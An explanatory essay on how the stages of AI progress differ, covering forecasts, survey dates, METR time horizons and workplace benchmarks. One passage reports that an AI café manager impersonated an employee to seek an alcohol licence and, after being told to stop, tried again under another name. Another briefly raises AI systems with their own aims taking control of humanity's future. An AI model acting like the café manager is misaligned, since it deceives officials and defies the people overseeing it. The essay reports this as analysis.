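# From Automating Tasks to Controlling Humanity's Future: How the Stages of AI Progress Differ

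## What are the stages, and why keep them apart?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people use their intelligence for, such as writing, programming, recognising faces or planning a delivery route. Forecasts about it mostly concern systems far more capable than today's, or in far wider use. Forecasters have many names for these systems, including powerful AI, human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI and superintelligence. The names overlap, and people often start an argument with one and finish it with another. Much of the confusion clears up if one asks whether a claim is about the work machines can take over, the economy as a whole, or who decides humanity's future in the very long run.

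At the task automation stage, AI does particular pieces of work that people used to do, while people still organise the whole. Programming is the clearest current example. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reports that, as of November 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code going into its codebase. This self-reported figure covers writing the code, not choosing what to build.

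Broad economic change means that AI alters output, employment or growth across most of the economy. This has not happened yet, so the example here is a forecast. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey of economists, technology workers and professional forecasters. In the survey's fastest scenarios, the economy grows at rates not seen since the Second World War, while the share of people who work or look for work falls.

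Control of the long-run future is different in kind from the other stages. AI systems, or people acting through them, would be able to set humanity's course in a way that others could not reverse. For example, a government might have AI surveillance and AI weapons so effective that no opposition, at home or abroad, could ever remove it. AI systems with their own aims might also have this kind of control, without a government behind them.

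This division is a way to sort claims, not a prediction that all three stages will happen or that they will happen in this order. Someone can believe that AI will soon write nearly all software and also that economic growth will stay at its current rate. Someone else can worry that an AI system will seize power without ever affecting measured economic growth.

### Capability, deployment and effect

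Even a claim about a single stage can be ambiguous, because it may refer to what a system can do, how widely people use it, or how that use changes the world. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) base their reading of AI forecasts on this distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. In their framework, a capability exists once any system has it, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include it. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

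The intervals between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI, because software spreads through the internet almost at once, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. But under their framework, the ChatGPT figure is evidence about deployment, not productivity. Factories in some places also bought electric motors fairly quickly, and the gains still came only after managers had rearranged the work.

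A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the first forecast is about what AI can do and the second is about how it affects employment.

This framework applies to each of the three stages. In task automation at a law firm, for example, a model may be able to draft contracts (capability), the firm may or may not let it (deployment), and the firm may then hire fewer junior lawyers or draft more contracts (effect). The same distinctions apply to control of the long-run future, but the stakes of waiting differ. Sarma and colleagues advise that safety and security measures should respond to capabilities, since a dangerous capability can matter before many people have access to it, whereas labour and education policy can wait for observed effects. That seems right, and it is a practical reason not to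 use the same trigger for every policy.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the American public with the staff of Anthropic, which published the study. More than half of the staff think that by 2030 AI could do at least four-fifths of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. Yet in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and the strength of that link is very similar. This suggests that the two groups disagree a great deal about how much of their work AI will be able to do, but fairly little about how that would affect unemployment. However, a company's employees are an unusual sample, and unemployment is only one effect of AI.

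### Where "transformative AI" came from

The best-known term that defines AI by its effect is "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016) set it out in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. He meant, roughly, AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted to ask whether AI could compare with the most important developments in history, while leaving aside questions such as whether a machine could be conscious.

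Since this leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a longer definition that AI can meet in any of three ways:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing another technology that goes on to be the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
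- A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of the transition.

Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other. This is because the short definition describes an effect, while the long one's condition about jobs describes a capability. AI that could do most jobs but that every government banned would meet that condition while changing very little. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* argues for the term "transformative AI" because it keeps attention on AI's impact on society, which is true of Karnofsky's short definition but only partly true of the long one.

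Readers also tend to picture too small a change. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was widespread and usually meant something much milder. To show how large a change the term implies, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. In the charts, the change that followed the first industrial revolution is much larger than any linked to the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

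Open Philanthropy put at least a 10% chance on transformative AI by 2036. Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that this meant developments in AI might by then have made the impact more or less certain, even if the world had not yet felt all of it. Similarly, the industrial revolution's eventual effect may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of it was still to come. On this reading, transformative AI could arrive in a year when the economic statistics look ordinary, and people might only be able to date it afterwards.

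In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky concentrated on one route to such a transition. He called it PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", meaning one or more AI systems that can do all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA may be narrower than AGI, and he used the idea partly to avoid the debate over whether machines will match people at everything. The argument for its importance is that new ideas need minds, and the number of human minds grows slowly. If AI systems can do the whole of research, people (or the systems) can make more copies of them, the copies can find cheaper ways to make still more, and the supply of minds stops limiting the supply of ideas. Today's systems cannot sustain this cycle by themselves, he wrote, because innovation still has to pass through people. Milestones for automating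 AI research in particular are the closest thing to a test of this idea.

PASTA shows how a fairly specific set of abilities might reshape the economy before AI has taken over most jobs. Someone can expect PASTA without expecting people to lose control. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky puts the chance that AI of roughly this kind arrives by 2100 at about two in three. If it does, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them soon cease to be the main force in world events. If that happens, he gives at least a 50% chance that the new main force can create a stable civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying these gives at least one in three for people losing their leading role and at least one in six for the lasting civilisation. The inputs are all judgements that readers need not share. But a reader who treats the forecast of transformative AI this century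 as his whole claim could overstate his confidence in the lasting civilisation by a factor of four.

### Levels of transformation

Other writers still used "transformative" loosely, for anything from new banking software to superintelligence. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) tried to tighten the term by looking at how historians and economists describe earlier technologies. They treat practical irreversibility as common to every transformative change, meaning that once the change has happened, no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Abolishing electricity now would probably kill an enormous number of people, because hospitals and trade depend on it. Nuclear weapons permanently changed the calculations of great powers. Even the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878 and is probably not the best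 arrangement of keys, has become too costly to replace.

Beyond irreversibility, they ask how broad a change is (how many parts of life it reaches) and how extreme it is (how large it is relative to its time). This gives them three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and the sign of it would be a rise in productivity throughout the economy. Radically transformative AI could shift the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends that had looked permanent. Its analogues are the agricultural and industrial revolutions rather than any single machine.

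Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" for their middle level, which covers changes on the scale of electricity or the combustion engine. Karnofsky would not count these, because they belong to what people usually call the second industrial revolution, which is on Muehlhauser's list of changes that are too small. Karnofsky's meaning corresponds to their radical level. It is best to keep "transformative AI" for his meaning and to warn the reader whenever an author departs from it.

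Their levels are an improvement for discussing the size of a change, but they don't match the stages of task automation, broad economic change and control. Most task automation fails their basic test because it is easy to reverse. An accounts department that lets AI sort its invoices can go back to clerks next month. Their middle and radical levels both describe broad economic change and differ in magnitude. Their narrow level contains some of the technologies most relevant to control, including their own examples of AI surveillance and swarms of armed drones. They concede that surveillance might have far wider consequences than "narrow" suggests if it produced a robust authoritarian state.

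Even at the radical level, the definition does not specify who is in control. The industrial revolution was irreversible, broad and extreme. It shifted power between classes and countries, sometimes brutally, but humans kept making the decisions and no group could permanently set humanity's course. An AI transition with the same trends in output, health and energy use might leave elected governments in charge, or a handful of people, or no people at all. The irreversibility test does not separate these outcomes either. It covers technologies that nobody can un-invent, such as electricity, as well as the lock-in of a ruling group or its values for a very long time, which would make somebody's choices irreversible.

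Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not claim that AI will move through their levels in order. They think a radical change might come without a lesser one first as a warning. A lesser change also may not lead to a greater one. Nuclear weapons transformed one domain but never led, at least directly, to a wider revolution.

### Scales of skill and autonomy

Much writing about AI progress grades the systems and leaves out their effects. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rank a system's performance against that of skilled adults, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and treat generality and autonomy as separate dimensions. OpenAI's five levels, which became public in 2024, are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and AI that can do the work of an organisation. The DeepMind scale is more careful because it separates skill from autonomy.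 OpenAI's scale places "agents", defined by how they work, above "reasoners", defined by a skill, and it is not obvious that the two belong on the same scale.

Other scales describe the work itself. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* uses automation levels from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), and Anthropic estimates that over 90% of its AI research and development is at or above AL3, "AI collaborates". This comes closer to measuring deployment because it describes how a company uses its systems, though only within one unusual industry.

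All these scales leave out the world around the machine. A mediocre system that searches a state's police files may have changed that world far more than a superhuman one in a sealed laboratory. Autonomy is also a poor guide to control, because an agent can work for days unsupervised without having power over anybody, while a tool with no autonomy can help a dictator stay in office. Whether people could still overrule or remove a system depends on laws, institutions and who can shut it down.

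Nate Silver, an American forecaster, devised the Technological Richter Scale to rank technologies by their impact. It puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports expert forecasts of where AI will be on the scale in 2040. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance of level 8, 24% of level 9 and 11% of level 10. These forecasts are useful because they concern impact rather than test scores. But the scale puts the rise of humans only one level above agriculture, even though it is the only item on the list that changed which species shapes the planet's future.

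### What the survey dates measure

The distinctions matter most when someone forecasts a year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. The forecast reached a 50% chance of every occupation being fully automatable much later, in 2116.

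Both questions are about capability. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore roles such as jury service in which being human is the point. Neither date is therefore a forecast of broad economic change, let alone of lost control. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly treat the 69 years between the dates as the time AI would need to spread from the laboratory into workplaces, describing the question about occupations as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability. They also attach a different survey's definition, about most professions and a typical human, to the 2047 question.

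Once both questions are about capability, their answers hardly fit together. An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would remain, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Psychologists call this sort of result a framing effect, in which people give different answers to questions with nearly the same meaning because the wording leads them to think of different things. The 774 participants who received the question about occupations first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Having in mind a job that is hard to automate may have pushed their answers later, though no one has shown that this is the cause.

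The discrepancy also appeared in the 2016 round of the survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), where respondents forecast full automation of labour in 122 years. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky compares the resulting date of about 2138 with the forecast of about 2061 for machines that can do every task. He adds that a random subset of respondents, asked about single milestones, expected the automation of AI research around 2104, although AI research is itself a task. He concludes that the respondents were not thinking very hard about the questions. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, acknowledges in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that its headline date is biased because it leaves out the much later answers about full automation.

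The newest round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the date by which researchers give machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task has moved earlier, to 2042, and the date for all occupations is still 56 years later. The paper says it is unclear why the gap is so large. The responses date from December 2024, so the 2042 estimate was already 21 months old when it was published. About one in ten of the researchers invited responded, and the paper says its sample probably includes too few from the leading AI companies.

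Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who answered in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. Their question was constructed differently from the one the researchers answered, so the date does not necessarily mean that the panel is more cautious.

| Source, and when people answered | What has to be true | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
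| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Portfolio on AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Portfolio on AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation is automatable | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if this happens before 2100 |

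For the panel, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Physical work drops out, which makes the target easier than "every task", and so does the permission to cost more than a person. Comparison with top professionals makes it harder. (A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's own post describes the bar differently again, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

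The year 2050 is also conditional. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the midpoint only if they do. Together, the two medians imply about a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance would reach 50% several years later, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.

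Asking what panelists will agree on raises a subtler problem, because a forecast of other people's future opinions may track the truth closely, or it may track how experts are likely to use a contested word. The Institute had presented another of the panel's results as a plain probability, when it was a forecast of the share of panelists who would say that a certain scenario had happened. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, credits the online writer titotal with getting this corrected.

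Looser wording leads to earlier dates, and some people say the date has already passed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, well short of every task, better than the median person paid to do them. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), AGI meant a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The poll was small and not rigorous, but 22% of respondents said that such a system already exists.

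## How much work can AI now do at the level of single tasks?

It is easier to judge whether AI can match a well-trained person on a single task than on a whole job, because the tasks in a job can differ a lot in how hard they are for a machine. Someone who writes a research newsletter, for instance, also analyses data, draws charts, deals with editors' comments and copies the finished article onto a website.

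A task is exposed to AI if AI could make a noticeable difference to how people do it. This is a weak claim, because it covers anything from a slightly faster search to full automation. Assistance means that a person does the task with AI's help and still steers and checks the work. Unaided completion at acceptable quality means that the system receives the assignment and returns something its user can use as it stands. It is easy to mistake assistance for unaided completion, because both can count as success. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. (An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions by itself, such as running commands or opening files.)

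Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) illustrates the strictest standard. In February 2026, a writer at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave agents three of his own tasks. The first was to rebuild the web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The agent made a working site, but many of the site's predictions were far from the real model's. The second was to write an article from data he supplied. After two rounds of feedback, totalling about forty comments, he still preferred to start from scratch. The third was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes him about two hours and is mostly drudgery. One agent copied the main text to the first site but invented the footnotes.

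He estimated a 50% chance that AI would do these tasks to his satisfaction by late 2027, around the start of 2029 and mid-2028 respectively. He was only one person, spent up to an hour on each task, and used models that newer ones have since replaced. The ranking is still informative because he expected AI to take longer to master the article than the web page, even though he found the article easier to write.

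### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, made the best-known attempt to measure AI's task ability on a single scale. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that a task's length is a sensible measure of its difficulty, because AI agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to complete many steps in a row.

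METR starts with about 230 tasks in some 80 families, according to its note on modelling choices (METR, 2026). The tasks come from three sets, which cover small computer operations, a broader range of software engineering, and research engineering in machine learning (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). A task's length is the time that people with relevant expertise take to do it. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, which gives its success rate on that task.

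METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. One way to write it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 0.8. Epoch AI also describes the result as the longest task that a model can complete, but this is too loose. A model with a four-hour horizon fails some one-hour tasks and completes some eight-hour ones.

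METR's measurements of how long tasks take humans are a weak point. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin points out that these people hadn't worked with the code before. An employee who worked on that software every day might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases, so a "ten-hour" task might take that employee one hour.

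### Progress and the limits of the scale

The table gives rounded figures from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, except in the last row, which gives METR's later estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, a large Anthropic model.

| Model | Date | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
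| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The growth rate depends on where one starts counting. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months for models since 2019. Wiblin gives four months for the period since mid-2024. When METR released a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its figures implied 89 days for models since 2024, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to a fifth. Over two years, 16 hours would grow to about a month of full-time work with seven-month doublings, half a year with four-month doublings, and more than two years with 89-day doublings.

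The faster rates may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the January release, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its reasoning is that companies have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. They can't keep expanding it so quickly once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets.

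Equal steps on METR's scale are also not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress from GPT-4 to o1 less impressive, since most of it fell within the range where difficulty hardly changes. But it doesn't account for the acceleration since then, which came on longer tasks, where difficulty rises faster with length.

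In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it then had. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, including plenty that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and as Lee notes, METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. The set had even fewer tasks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview. "At least 16 hours" is best taken as a lower bound, which makes it unsuitable for calculating a growth rate.

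METR responded with a new round of tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that require judgement.

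### How reliable is an agent at its horizon?

An agent with a 50% horizon of *h* has a 50% chance of finishing a task of length *h*. One natural model assumes that the agent fails at random, at a constant rate. Its chance of finishing would then halve with every additional *h* of task length, and it would have an 80% chance on tasks of length *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third of *h*.

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, discusses a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (METR's more exact figure was 289 minutes). If the breakdown rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes on the same tasks. METR later suggested in a note that its 80% figures should perhaps be about 20% higher, and that even a 50% increase is hard to rule out. A 50% increase would still put Opus 4.5's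 80% horizon at about 40 minutes.

The gap means that the success rate starts to fall at short task lengths but then falls slowly as tasks get longer. On METR's curve, those two horizons imply that doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by only about a third. At twice its 50% horizon, Opus 4.5 would succeed 40% of the time, compared with 25% for the agent that breaks down at random.

The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. Wiblin relays a METR rule of thumb that, of the tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the model completes about a third every time, a third some of the time and a third never. More attempts help only with the middle group. An employer who can tell which tasks belong to the first group may be able to depend on the agent for work far longer than 27 minutes, but otherwise someone has to check everything.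 The gap therefore doesn't show that an agent will fail a fifth of the time on any given half-hour task, and it is very little evidence about tasks outside software.

The 50% and 80% horizons don't always rise together either. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5 came out about three months later with a 50% horizon more than twice as long, but an 80% horizon only two minutes longer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) shows METR's 80% horizon later reaching about 4 hours with Mythos Preview, although the tasks had changed by then.

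An 80% success rate is still too low for many employers. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph with a 50% bar does not measure reliable performance and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. His objection is reasonable. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 90% gives a horizon of about seven minutes, but that number depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on observation. Some newer tests measure consistency directly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions on a test of financial spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts.

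### Two tests built from paid work

METR's tasks are mostly about software. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, from real estate brokers to personal financial advisers, and experienced professionals wrote its tasks. Each is a well-specified piece of computer work, and graders compare the model's answer with a professional's without knowing which is which. Wiblin reports that when OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best models beat the professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time.

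The graders had changed from people to AI systems in the meantime, and people might well be less generous. Wiblin argues that the models must still have improved a good deal, because less than a year earlier, AI graders also preferred the human answers. OpenAI has since made GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. According to IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on this test, but without the underlying scores, the gain doesn't show how much of the work the model can do.

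The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person more than 11 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. In the first results, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. These results predate Claude Opus 4.5, so they are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

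The first GDPval result is a more useful comparison because it came out within weeks of this one. Models of the same generation won about 40% of the comparisons in GDPval but successfully completed 2.5% of the projects in this test. Part of the reason is that much of GDPval's output is documents and spreadsheets, whereas many freelance projects require the agent to operate design software and look closely at the result. Epoch AI reports that METR's horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, so a five-hour horizon can become as short as three minutes.

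It matters at least as much whether a test scores separate tasks or whole projects. If a project has ten parts that all have to be right, an agent that does each part acceptably 70% of the time, independently of the others, will deliver an acceptable project less than 3% of the time. The same agent would score 70% on a test of separate tasks and about 3% on a test of whole projects. In real projects, a client may forgive one flaw, and failures tend to occur together. But the pattern shows up with stronger models too. On AA-Briefcase, a test launched in mid-2026 that requires a month's work in fields like product management, Wiblin found that Fable 5 did many specific things well but completed everything in a task only about 3% of the time.

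GDPval is therefore the better guide to how much AI can help someone who has already divided the work into tasks, while the Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether a client could replace the freelancer with AI.

### Clean and messy work

Much work, unlike a freelance project, comes without a written brief, and METR acknowledges that its tasks are far from such work. Witkin cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ, including automatic scoring, no other agents to cooperate or compete with, little need to economise on resources, and few mistakes with serious consequences. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

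Data from inside the AI companies show rapid improvement, as METR's graph does, though from a much lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could handle at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that METR's graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

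Naam is more pessimistic after looking at the same company's data at 80% success. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, and he gives 9 minutes for similar data from Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict. Some of the difference in horizon length may arise because METR timed people who were new to the code. If this inflates human times tenfold, the top of the suggested range, the messiness of real work and other differences would still have to account for a factor of three or four. Naam and OpenAI may both be right about growth, since agents may be completing many more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

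Success also depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Coding had the lowest success rate of the three, even though it is supposed to be what AI does best, so a task isn't "clean" just because it involves writing code.

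Vending-Bench 2 simulates an even messier task, running a business. A model receives $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can. Wiblin reports that models' final balances rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in the year to mid-2026, while the test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. He is unsure how much weight to give the test, since the best strategy involves negotiating suppliers' prices down to almost nothing and selling only high-margin items such as family-sized Doritos. Some recent models have also scored worse because their developers trained them to behave more ethically.

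The company Andon Labs has put AI managers in charge of a real café in Stockholm and a real shop in San Francisco. The café's manager, "Mona", arranged electricity and broadband. It supervises two baristas through the messaging service Slack and usually orders coffee when it's needed. It also made up a floor plan for an application to the police, ordered 120 eggs although the café can't cook them, and impersonated an employee while trying to get an alcohol licence. After being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

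The losses prove little by themselves, because there are only two businesses, neither has a human-run equivalent for comparison, and most new cafés fail anyway. The managers' behavior is more informative. Both handle daily operations fairly well, but the shop's manager does almost no long-term strategic planning.

METR found a similar weakness in more controlled tests in November. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

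### Missing abilities or a lag in training?

Some researchers think agents fail at messy work because they lack an ability that more training of the current kind won't supply. They usually point to continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. A new employee who orders eggs for a café with no cooker will probably not do it twice, and after six months he knows the suppliers and the regular customers. Today's models mostly stop learning when training ends, and then depend on notes and what fits in their working memory. If this is the obstacle, higher scores on clean tasks will be of little use in predicting when AI can hold down a job.

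The other explanation is that AI will learn messy work later than other kinds. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, as it can with much of coding and mathematics. Companies have also put more effort into coding than into any other skill, partly because it sells. On this view, the shop's manager is bad at strategy because nobody has trained it much in that skill yet.

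Recent history somewhat supports this second view. In autumn 2025, people commonly said that agents would stay unreliable until someone solved continual learning or made another major advance. A few months later, programmers were giving agents substantial projects, though Wiblin could find no progress on the supposed obstacles, only more training and computing power. But the argument is weaker for work whose results take months to appear. A company can't train an agent by running thousands of real cafés for a year each, and an agent trained in a simulated café learns what works in the simulation, which may not work in a real one.

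How far AI lags on messy work depends on whether the gap is a fixed multiple or a growing one. Epoch AI says that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but were doubling about twice a year, much like METR's main series. A fixed gap of this size is five to seven doublings, or a delay of roughly three years. If messy work improves more slowly than clean work, the delay keeps growing. Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions in forecasting AI's effects. He knows of no test that can settle it, because there is no common unit for measuring improvement at algebra and at managing baristas.

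A job also doesn't disappear once AI can do the tasks it involves today. The Epoch AI writer expects to keep his job for some years after agents can do all three of his test tasks, because he will spend his time on whatever they still do badly. He gives the example of the organisation's podcast. If AI wrote better interview questions than the staff do, the hard part would become understanding a guest's answer well enough to ask the right follow-up.

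## Why has task automation not yet transformed the economy?

When AI takes over a task, the gain to the economy depends on the task's share of total spending. If a task accounts for 5% of all costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the economy saves about half a percent. This rule, known as Hulten's theorem, works well as long as the savings are small.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied this rule to the whole economy. His estimate first circulated in 2024, and the cautious case about AI still starts from it. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects, weighted by what they contribute to GDP, by the average cost saving on them:

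$$4.6\% \times 14.4\% \approx 0.66\%$$

The 0.66% is the gain over the full ten years in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In a $30 trillion economy, about the size of America's, that would be worth roughly $200 billion a year by the end of the decade. It would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth.

Acemoglu took an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and assumed that using it would be profitable in 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He averaged the results of two early experiments, on writing and customer support, to estimate that AI would reduce the labour needed for each of these tasks by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of costs, so the total cost of each task would fall by about 14.4%.

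The most outdated figure is the 23%, the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate. It comes from research on computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for one purpose, whereas a law firm and a bakery can now subscribe to the same chatbot. If automating all the exposed tasks (20% of the total) were profitable, the formula would give a productivity gain of about 2.9% over ten years.

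Other estimates are higher. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate, in a reply cited in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). With the saving held at 14.4%, AI would have to affect about half of all tasks to produce a gain that large. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses Acemoglu's framework, but takes its inputs from newer studies and counts a wider range of occupations. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the formula's inputs.

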